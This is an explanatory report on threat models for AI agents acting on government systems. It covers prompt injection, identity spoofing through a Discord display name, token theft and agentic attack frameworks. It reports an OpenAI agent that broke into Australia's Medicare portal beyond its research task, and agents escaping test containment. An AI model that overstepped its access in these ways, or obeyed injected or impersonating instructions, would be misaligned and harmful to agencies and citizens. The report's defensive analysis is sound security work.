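# Threat models for autonomous AI agents acting on government systems

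## What agents do on government systems and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) that chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person approving each step. By this definition, a program that looks up a taxpayer's record, requests a missing document and files a refund claim is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to claim the refund is not. The US tax authority, the US drug regulator and Ukraine's digital ministry now run or pilot agents that work with official records.

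A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, how harm could come about and what would prevent it. Security engineers write one before a system goes live, so that they know which defences to build, and return to it when the system changes. Agents with access to official records bring five threats in particular:

- Identity spoofing: a person or program passes itself off as another.
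- Privilege escalation: an agent comes to act with more rights than its owner meant it to have.
- Resource abuse: an agent uses up computing power, money or staff time that a public service needs.
- Delayed revocation: an agent keeps its access after somebody has decided to withdraw it.
- Audit evasion: an agent's actions leave no record, or a record from which nobody can tell who did what.

### The parts of an agent

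*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four allied countries, describes an agent as a language model connected to tools, data sources, memory and a planning process, with privileges that determine what it may do.

On its own, the model can only produce text. The software around it sends it a block of text containing the user's instruction, any relevant documents, notes saved in memory from earlier sessions and a list of the available tools. The model's output either answers the user or names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a claim number. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the block of text and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the task is complete or the software stops it. Most of the tools are ordinary programs that query a database, submit a form or send an email.

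The model can output a request for any action, so the only reliable limits are those that other systems enforce when they receive the request. The model also receives instructions and documents in the same block of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, which is the basis of the attack called prompt injection.

A system that receives a request must also identify who sent it. A principal is any person, program or agent that the system can identify and grant rights to. A principal identifies itself with a credential, meaning a secret such as a password or a cryptographic proof. An identity service checks the credential and usually issues an access token, a time-limited credential that lets its holder make certain requests. The token's scope is the set of actions and data it covers.

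Agencies and users can instead give the agent a person's own login. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, pointed out that the agent can then have the same access as the person, even when the person wants it to do only a few tasks.

### What agencies have let agents do

Ukraine's Diia.AI completes whole services for citizens inside Diia, the state's portal and app for public services. It started in September 2025 with one service, the income certificate. A user types a request, and the agent fills in the data and sends the finished certificate to the user's email and portal account, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation*. In May 2026 the ministry added residency certificates for adults and children, and notices of traffic fines with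 a payment link, according to its *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The agent therefore handles personal data and issues official documents, but none of these services decides what a person owes or receives.

Diia.AI was still in open beta testing at that point. The ministry says that personal data stays within Diia's secured perimeter and does not enter the public version of Gemini, the Google model on which the agent runs, but no outside audit accompanies this assurance. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, listed the difficulties as scaling, integration with the state registries, load and above all security. His team had planned for 150,000 requests a month but within weeks expected 300,000.

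The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sets tighter limits on its agents. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (November 2025) reported that the IRS was introducing Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, in its Office of Chief Counsel, Taxpayer Advocate Service and Office of Appeals. The agency's workforce had fallen that year from 100,000 to about 75,000. The agents help staff review documents and data that taxpayers supply, according to *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes* by the law firm Roetzel & Andress. A Salesforce executive said in KTVU's *IRS to roll out Salesforce AI agents following workforce reduction* that the agents may not make final decisions or disburse funds.

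A separate IRS pilot concerns suspected fraud. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* quotes an IRS director who wants the agent to read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build the case and hand it to an employee for a decision. These limits are a vendor's and an official's descriptions of what the agents are for. A ban on disbursing funds protects the funds only if the payment system rejects such a request from the agent, and an instruction to the model would be a much weaker safeguard.

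The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made optional agentic tools available to all employees for multi-step work such as pre-market reviews, inspections and meeting management. It later added custom agents to Elsa, its internal AI assistant, and merged more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform that it is connecting to Elsa. The agency says its experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of outputs, but the connection still matters for security. Staff used to choose which documents to upload into a chat. Once the connection is complete, Elsa's permissions will largely determine which documents it uses.

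Most US federal deployments keep a person in charge of major decisions, according to ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide by a working group of government and industry specialists in identity systems. Some of the industry members work for companies that sell such systems, which may bias the guide's calls for new ones. Britain's GOV.UK Chat is below all of these deployments on the scale. It gives no answers outside government guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), so a successful attack would produce a bad answer without affecting any records. But Anthropic, which supplies its model, has described a planned employment assistant for GOV.UK as an agentic system that guides people through government processes.

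### A hypothetical benefits agent

A hypothetical agent works for an agency that pays income support. It reads documents that the public sends in, queries tax records at a second agency, changes payments and writes to a case log. This goes a little further than the deployments above. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that machines already handle some adjudication on the Kansas labour department's rebuilt platform, while staff concentrate on cases that need judgement.

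Suppose a claimant sends in a payslip showing that her hours have fallen. A caseworker opens the claim and tells the agent to update the award.

1. The caseworker has signed in with her own credential, so the benefits system can identify the person behind the instruction. It logs the instruction and the time.
2. The agent presents its own credential to the agency's identity service, with proof that the caseworker started the task. The service issues an access token that lasts an hour and covers this claim only. Part of the caseworker's authority has now passed to the agent. A sequence of such grants, from a person to an agent and on to further agents, is a delegation chain.
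3. The agent's software sends the instruction, the payslip and the claim history to the model. The payslip came from outside the agency, so it has crossed a trust boundary, a line at which a system has to check data or requests before relying on them.
4. The model's output calls for an earnings query, and the software sends one to the tax agency with the token. There a policy decision point, the central service that decides whether to allow a request, checks which agent is asking, on whose behalf and for what data. Both agencies log the query.
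5. The model's output now calls for a payment of $455 a month in place of $410. The payment system checks that the token covers this claim and this kind of change, and sends any large increase to the caseworker for approval. It then changes the record and logs the old amount, the new amount and the principal responsible.
6. The agent writes an entry in the case log that gives the reason for the change and the documents behind it.

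The agent wrote the case log, so that log may be wrong in the same way as the decision it describes, whereas the payment system produced its log independently. If the agency had lent the agent the caseworker's login, the tax agency would have seen only a caseworker with all her usual rights, and both agencies' system logs would have recorded everything the agent did under her name. ATARC similarly complains that the audit trails of OAuth, the protocol behind most modern login systems, cannot distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

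### What sets government systems apart

A company can generally let its agent do whatever the company may lawfully do, but an official needs a legal power for each act. Under the IRS manual for the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers in difficulty with the agency, staff resolve issues themselves where they have statutory or delegated authority. Elsewhere, they have to press other parts of the IRS to act through formal requests and orders. An agent's permissions need to follow the same legal limits. If the benefits agent's token lets it change a kind of payment that the caseworker has no power to alter, the agent can act unlawfully even without an attacker.

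Citizens also have little choice about whether the government holds their records. A taxpayer who distrusts the tax authority cannot move her file to another one, as a bank customer could move her account, and a claimant who refuses to report her earnings will probably lose the benefit. A leak can also do lasting damage, because an income history, unlike a stolen card number, cannot be replaced.

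The IRS director who described the fraud pilot also said at a conference that legislation and regulation constrain data sharing across agencies, and that he would like to share more, FedScoop reports. Each new data-sharing link means that one agency has to judge requests from an AI agent that another agency runs. In the example, the tax agency cannot see the caseworker, so it has to rely on the benefits agency's assurance that she exists and that she started the task.

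Much government software is old. PYMNTS reports that the Kansas labour department was running on 1970s technology when the pandemic began, that its system was available only 65% of the time, and that replacing it took 29 months. Software that old may be unable to check each request or tell an agent from a clerk, in which case the agency has to check requests before they reach it. Routine maintenance is also a problem. FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* reports that six of the seven IRS information systems that inspectors sampled for fiscal 2026 had critical vulnerabilities that the agency had not fixed within the required 30 days. Limiting an agent's permissions provides little protection if the system that enforces them has a known vulnerability.

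Contractors complicate all of this, because an agency seldom runs an agent alone. Salesforce supplies the IRS's AI agents, and Google supplies the model for Diia.AI and the cloud platform for the FDA's assistant. An agency may therefore depend on a company for some of its logs and for the ability to switch the agent off.

Finally, public bodies have to keep records and give reasons. IRS rules give taxpayers the right to be told of decisions about their accounts and to receive clear explanations of the outcomes. The benefits agency's log therefore has a legal use as well as a technical one, because the agency may be unable to defend a correct decision if the log doesn't show why a payment changed. It is unsettled how far the duty extends, and ATARC lists as open questions whether an agent's memory is a federal record and how agencies should preserve chains of decisions for Freedom of Information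 Act requests.

### Four questions and six categories

Threat modelling means answering four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did it work?

For the benefits agent, the team answers the first question with a diagram of the parts, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries. There are at least four boundaries, where the agent meets the public's documents, the tax agency, the payment system and the contractor that hosts the model. The team then asks what could go wrong at each boundary. For each answer, it chooses a response, which may be a new check, a narrower permission or the removal of a function that is not worth the risk. The team answers the last question by testing. To confirm that it can switch the agent off, for example, it has to do so and time how long each system keeps accepting the agent's requests.

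STRIDE is an established checklist for the second question. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as another principal), tampering (changing data or code without authority), repudiation (acting so that nobody can prove who was responsible), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) applies it to agents in businesses. The paper identifies nine threats, gives each a STRIDE label and rates its likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection. Four of the nine closely match threats listed at the start of this section.

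| Threat | STRIDE category | Example in the benefits agent | Likelihood, impact and detection difficulty, per Narajala and Narayan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity spoofing | Spoofing | An outsider with a stolen token queries tax records as the agent | High, critical, high |
| Privilege escalation | Elevation of privilege | Text in an uploaded letter leads the agent to change a payment on another claim | High, critical, high |
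| Resource abuse | Denial of service | A flood of long documents uses up the month's computing budget | High, medium, low |
| Audit evasion | Repudiation | The logs show a changed payment but not who ordered it | Medium, severe, extreme |
| Delayed revocation | No single category | The tax agency still answers an agent that the benefits agency has switched off | Not among the nine |

The ratings are judgements based on published research, theoretical analysis and comments from a panel of seven specialists. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that they did not test the threats extensively against live systems. The two lists also match less closely than the table suggests. Tampering and information disclosure have no rows of their own because, in the benefits agent, they are mostly results of the other threats, such as altered payments and exposed tax records. Tampering can also be a cause, as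 when an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory. Narajala and Narayan class an attack that overwhelms human reviewers with trivial alerts as denial of service, although its purpose may be to hide something from the audit.

Delayed revocation is harder to place in STRIDE, which sorts harmful acts by kind, because it determines how long any of those acts can continue. Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or right before it would have expired. When it comes late, the agent can keep using rights that it should no longer have. Elevation of privilege is the closer match, but the agency granted those rights properly and then failed to take them back everywhere. The delay isn't spoofing, since the credential is genuine and the agent is the one it claims to be. What happens next could fall under any of the six headings. A thief who uses the old token is spoofing, an agent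 that goes on altering payments is tampering, and one that goes on reading tax files is disclosing information.

The exposure window is the time between an agent's first harmful action and the moment every system refuses its requests. Suppose the benefits agent makes its first wrong payment at 9.00, receives a new one-hour token at 9.05, and is disabled by staff at 9.20. The payment system checks every request with the policy decision point, so it refuses the agent at once. The tax agency checks only that the token is genuine, unexpired and wide enough in scope, so it keeps answering the agent's requests until 10.05. The exposure window is 65 minutes, and for the last 45 of them benefits staff believe the agent is off. If they had noticed the problem and disabled the agent at 9.10, the window would still have been 65 minutes. It would have been shorter if the token had expired sooner or if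 the tax agency had checked on each request whether the token had been revoked.

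## Where the threat comes from

Staff could cut the benefits agent off from payments at 9.20 because the agency controlled its account. They would have fewer options against somebody else's agent. Suppose the benefits agency finds that something read thousands of claim records overnight. There are three possible explanations:

- A criminal group sent its own agent to steal them.
- A research company asked its agent for figures on low pay, and the agent reached the records through a flaw in a public web page.
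- The agency's own agent read them, because it made a mistake or because a document it was processing contained an attacker's instructions.

The traffic may look similar in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The agency can revoke its own agent's credentials, and any system that checks for revocation will then refuse the agent's requests. If an outsider's agent never had a credential from the agency, the agency can only block its requests by recognising their network address or pattern. The agent keeps running elsewhere and can try again from a new address.

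| Source | What it starts with | What it can reach | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's agent | A target and an objective, sometimes with stolen credentials | Anything exposed to the internet, then whatever the accounts it takes over can reach | Patch or remove exposed systems, block the traffic, revoke any account the agent has taken over |
| An outside organisation's agent that exceeds its task | A legitimate task and usually no account at the agency | Public pages, and anything behind them that a flaw exposes | Patch, remove and block as above, and ask the owner to stop the agent |
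| The agency's own agent | Valid credentials and a place inside the agency's systems | Every record and action that its permissions cover | Narrow its permissions, require approval for some actions, revoke its credentials, switch it off |

A count of "AI agent incidents" can combine different kinds of threat. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but that total includes both agents that people used for attacks and systems that escaped containment. The total is therefore little help to an agency deciding whether to spend money on patching or on tighter permissions for its own agents.

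### Attackers' agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used an AI coding agent to spy on roughly 30 government and industry targets. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* reports that the agent carried out most of the operation, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The details come from Anthropic, whose own product was misused.

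Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, argues that the agent moved quickly between systems because it was already authorised to reach most of what it needed. He treats this as a lesson about the agents that agencies deploy. But the victims never authorised the spies' agent to do anything. If it could move freely, the accounts it had taken over had too much access, which the victims needed to restrict.

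By the summer of 2026, attackers could download similar automation for free in agentic offensive frameworks, which are tools that use language models to carry out stages of an intrusion. The best known is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. The developer said it was for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses.

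Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how an operator gives the ARTEX framework a target and an objective in ordinary language. The framework splits the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents. The agents run existing security tools and use the results of each step to choose the next. The operator watches on a dashboard and can intervene.

ARTEX has no model of its own. It connects to outside models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, although Chinese models predominate on the attackers' installations that analysts have examined, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The models behind ARTEX's agents are commercial and open-source, although the FBI calls the agents "super intelligence" agents.

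This makes the tool hard to withdraw. The developer took the original down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate. Shivam reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, of which 1,608 were still open to the public internet. A model provider can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can connect the tool to another provider's model.

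The FBI issued its warning on 13 November 2026 and listed government among the sectors that attackers had targeted since at least August. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. That figure doesn't show how long a typical attack takes.

The figures for damage need similar care. The FBI's original text describes a compromise of a cloud backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas on a shared cloud service. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version six days later that describes only attempted sign-ins to those tenants, a much weaker claim. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised tenants, about 7% of the total.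 It also reports a finding by another company, CrowdStrike, that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine.

Both success counts are minimums, so the true rates may be higher. Still, they suggest that many attempts fail and that attackers can tolerate the failures. South Korean police arrested only seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX.

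The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, followed with an alert on 30 November. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says CISA had observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's warning because CISA worked on the incidents itself. But CISA did not say how many there were or which federal agencies they affected, as MeriTalk points out. Readers cannot tell from the alert how common the attacks are or how often they succeed.

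CISA's main claim is that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks, so attackers can pursue more organisations by more routes, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. This broadly fits the FBI's account, which describes ARTEX as particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services. Those systems were weak points long before attackers used agents.

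However, greater scale changes which systems are at risk. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that agents remove this shortage, because computing power is cheap enough to examine forgotten web addresses and old interfaces closely. An agency can therefore keep the list of techniques in its threat model, but it should raise the estimated likelihood of an attack on any system that seemed too obscure to attack.

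Speed matters most for patching and decisions. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is roughly right, the 30-day deadline that six of the seven sampled IRS systems missed would be too long even if met. Roth adds that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline still takes an hour.

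CISA's recommended defences are mostly familiar ones:

- Take systems off the public internet where possible, and patch the rest promptly, starting with the most dangerous vulnerabilities.
- Require sign-in methods that resist phishing.
- Give each account the fewest permissions it needs.
- Divide the network, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others.
- Send logs to a separate, protected system and watch for sudden bursts of activity.
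- Name the people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has approved and tested in advance.

The last of these directly addresses Roth's delay, since nobody has to find a senior official at 3am. A day after the alert, the FBI began promoting its own six-step programme, Countershift (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026).

Defenders have one advantage for now, which is that the frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous traffic because their operators favour speed over stealth. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends decoys, Help Net Security reports. These are systems or files that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so any contact with them is a warning. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cautions in a draft briefing that the decoys will have to change as the frameworks do.

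### Outside agents that exceed their task

An outside organisation's agent can break into a government system without anybody intending an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did this to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agency Services Australia uses this portal to publish figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme it runs.

Emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November allow a fairly exact timeline. These are the main events in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

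- **19 June, about 4–5am (18 June in Coordinated Universal Time):** An internal OpenAI agent, which lacks the usual safeguards of the company's public models, is researching medical spending. It tries and fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
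- **10 September, 2.42am:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12pm:** The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.

According to OpenAI's email, its model discovered that it could run commands on the server by way of the portal's public reporting page, and it needed no login to do so. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

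Services Australia had no credential to revoke, because the agent never used one. It could have fixed the flaw beforehand or kept internal files off the public-facing server, and either step would have worked equally well against a criminal. It could also have checked the portal's logs for unusual activity. Instead it learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email, which its staff found 84 days after the event. Other people could still have found the flaw until at least mid-September.

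Only OpenAI could stop the agent itself or find out what else it had done. This is the main practical difference from an ARTEX attack, where the operator has no reason to help the victim, but it also makes the agency depend on the developer's candour and speed. OpenAI sent the email about four weeks after its security team documented the incident. Services Australia noticed it a day and a half later, and news of the incident reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent. A monitored contact point for AI developers would have shortened the delay after the email at little cost.

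The public evidence for these events varies in quality. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability through its own testing, and that the government said publicly that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The account of the agent's individual actions and the assurance about patient records came from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. His statement supports OpenAI's account, but the government has not published the evidence behind it.

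Sources differ on the number of systems involved. HeadTopics reports that the agent accessed three government websites, whereas UA.News refers to Services Australia and three other systems. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its rapid review, but it released only the recommendations and withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

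The legal position is also unclear. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police explained the lack of an investigation more narrowly, saying that nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents and acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese has promised such a duty, but the published recommendations only ask officials to consider one and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

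OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites in the summer of 2026. As in Australia, the developer disclosed the incidents itself. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models shortly after the disclosure. Probing a site can mean only testing it for weaknesses, so the US incidents are not evidence of a second intrusion like the one in Australia.

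Officials elsewhere have begun to plan for agents that act outside their intended limits. ExecutiveGov reports that Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has pointed to incidents at three major AI companies in which systems escaped their isolated environments during cybersecurity tests. He expects autonomous agents to carry out a growing share of large cyberattacks. The incidents he cites support a narrower conclusion, that a developer's containment can fail during tests, so an agency should not rely on it to keep agents away from its public websites.

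### The agency's own agents

Unlike an intruder, an agency's own agent starts with valid credentials, and other systems expect its requests. Its reach depends on the permissions staff have given it and on how widely the systems it can access connect to others. Mathew noted that roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a US intelligence network, and warned that one system's actions could spread across all of them unless agencies set clear limits.

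The agent can do harm because someone attacks it or because it makes a mistake, and the two need different repairs. Suppose a claimant's letter contains hidden text telling the benefits agent to raise the payment on another claim, and the agent tries to do so. The agent has been hijacked by prompt injection, and the agency has to find out who wrote the text and whether other letters contain it. Now suppose the agent reads a weekly wage as a monthly one and raises a payment it should have cut. The agency then has to correct how the agent handles payslips and recheck earlier cases.

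In both cases the payment system receives a well-formed request from a trusted principal. Blocking by network address is useless because the request comes from an approved address. Narrow permissions help in both cases, though to different degrees. A token that covers one claim stops the agent from altering somebody else's, but it does not stop it from entering the wrong amount on the right claim. The agency needs a separate check on amounts or a person's approval to prevent that.

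There is little public evidence that government agencies' own agents have caused such harm. The warnings come mainly from vendors and officials and concern what could happen. At an industry event on 2 December 2026, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said agents could be "the most dangerous insider threat" that agencies will ever face, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. He did not cite an incident at an agency to support the claim, and his company sells products that restrict connections inside networks.

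Businesses offer some indirect evidence. In May an agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted a live database and its backups, and the company's chief executive blamed blanket permission to run such commands, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The article also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and government agencies may use agents for different work and with different permissions. The survey is therefore a reason to expect incidents in government, but it cannot show how often they occur.

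The small number of public cases is weak evidence that these agents are safe. An agency that lets its agent use an employee's login may record the agent's mistakes as the employee's. Agencies also have reasons to keep security failures quiet, and many of their agents are new.

Agencies have more control over this source than over the other two, provided that they set up the controls before anything goes wrong. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate told the December event that current deployments often lack a separate identity for each agent, a clear view of what it does, and a way to disable it quickly. If an agent has no separate identity, the agency may have to suspend an employee's account to stop it. Pillai's company is developing an automatic kill switch for agents, so he has an interest in the third gap.

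According to CISA's summary, the allied guidance on agentic AI recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Barlet advised agencies to enforce that limit in the network, by blocking every connection they have not explicitly authorised, rather than rely on the agent's instructions. Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for responding to incidents that happen anyway, as Townsend reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

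Some agencies are already working to limit what agents can access. Tony Brannum, chief information security officer at the US Department of Agriculture, said in August that his department was beginning to pilot agents with a focus on identity management and could no longer "just give the agent access to everything", according to MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*.

An outsider can also gain the access of an agency's own agent by stealing its token. The attacker's requests then carry the trusted agent's credential. Kovalsky recounts that this happened to customers of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, in August 2025. The agency can at least cut off this access by revoking the token, an option it did not have with the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

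People outside government may find it just as hard to tell who is contacting them. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the US Department of Transportation, suggested at the same August event that agents could take on a human persona and contact rental companies to verify reports of stolen vehicles. He considers it a strength that people cannot tell such agents from humans. But a rental company that gets used to these calls will need a way to check that each call comes from the government.

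## How identities are spoofed

The rental company's problem is how to tell whether a caller really acts for the government. The same problem arises whenever an agency's own systems receive a request. Identity spoofing succeeds when the receiver relies on something that an impostor can also produce, such as a copied token or a familiar name. AI agents are open to it in four main ways:

- An attacker steals a credential that belongs to an agent, or uses one that several agents share.
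- An agent works under a person's login, so other systems treat it as that person.
- Somebody claims in a conversation to be the agent's owner, and the agent acts on the claim.
- Somebody publishes a malicious agent or tool under a trusted name.

### Stolen and shared credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. If the benefits agency gives one key to five agents, the payment system cannot tell them apart, so an attacker who takes over the least important agent can pose as the one that changes payments. The agency also cannot cancel the key without stopping all five.

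In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so the stolen tokens could give the attackers access to those records at many organizations.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the page where the company posted updates, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, and later got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud platform and took the customers' tokens.

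According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, then searched the data for more passwords and keys. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

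One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The attacker logged in with the stolen credential on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out what the account contained. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. That text contained 104 keys to Cloudflare's services, of the kind customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the keys and replaced them all.

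Nothing checked whether the token's sender was the principal it was issued to. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses, and that they should treat any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere as suspect. The attacker's logins at Cloudflare came from addresses that Salesloft later listed as malicious. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those logins, and Cloudflare now recommends such rules for all third-party connections. But the attacker had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and the rule might have accepted requests sent from there.

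Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned that it was affected only on 23 August. None of these accounts describes manipulation of the chatbot's language model, and the same theft would have worked against any program that held the tokens. Agents are attractive targets because they often hold credentials for many systems.

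### Agents that use a person's login

When a caseworker gives an agent her login, the agent impersonates her, even though nobody intends to deceive. The benefits system checks her password or security key, but not whether a person or a program sends the requests that follow. A stronger sign-in method doesn't help, because she signs in herself and the agent then works in her open session.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent installed on a personal machine with OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, can by default use all the files, credentials and services on that machine. The researchers ran their own agents on separate virtual machines instead, so that an owner could grant access to one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar. An agency that lets staff install such software on work laptops may have agents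 acting as officials without having approved any of them.

### False claims of identity in conversation

Agents also take instructions by chat and email, where a display name may be the only sign of who is writing. Shapira and colleagues tested whether an impostor could exploit this. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent had its own email account and storage, could run system commands, and talked to people on Discord, a group chat service. Its owner had set it up and controlled its permissions.

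In the paper's case study 8, an agent called Ash ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and was owned by someone called Chris. A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the researcher's Discord user ID, which is permanent for each account, had not changed.

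Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its warnings about the researcher there. It accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it began preparing a system shutdown and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of its dealings with people. It also accepted a new name and administrator.

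The system should have compared the sender's permanent ID with the owner's in every channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on Discord and that other platforms may not offer a stable ID. This approach also relies on the model to make the check, and these agents could edit their own instruction files. It would be safer for the software around the model to compare the IDs and block privileged requests from anyone but the owner.

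Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, but a single case cannot show how often the attack would work on this model or others. It is also unclear why Ash refused in one channel, because it had both the researcher's ID and a history of suspicious requests there, and either could have mattered. These agents also had unusually wide powers, including unrestricted system commands. A benefits agent that made the same mistake would do less damage if the payment system still limited what it could change.

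The impostor may also be an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent it tested had used false identities.

### Malicious agents and tools under trusted names

Some agents choose tools, or other agents to help them, from a catalogue while they work. An attacker can publish a malicious entry under a legitimate name or one very like it. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this "squatting". Suppose the benefits agent looks for a tool that reads payslips and picks one whose name differs by a single character from the approved tool's. The attacker then receives every payslip the agent processes. The text the tool returns can also contain a prompt injection. According to the guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker may get a malicious tool chosen through its description alone.

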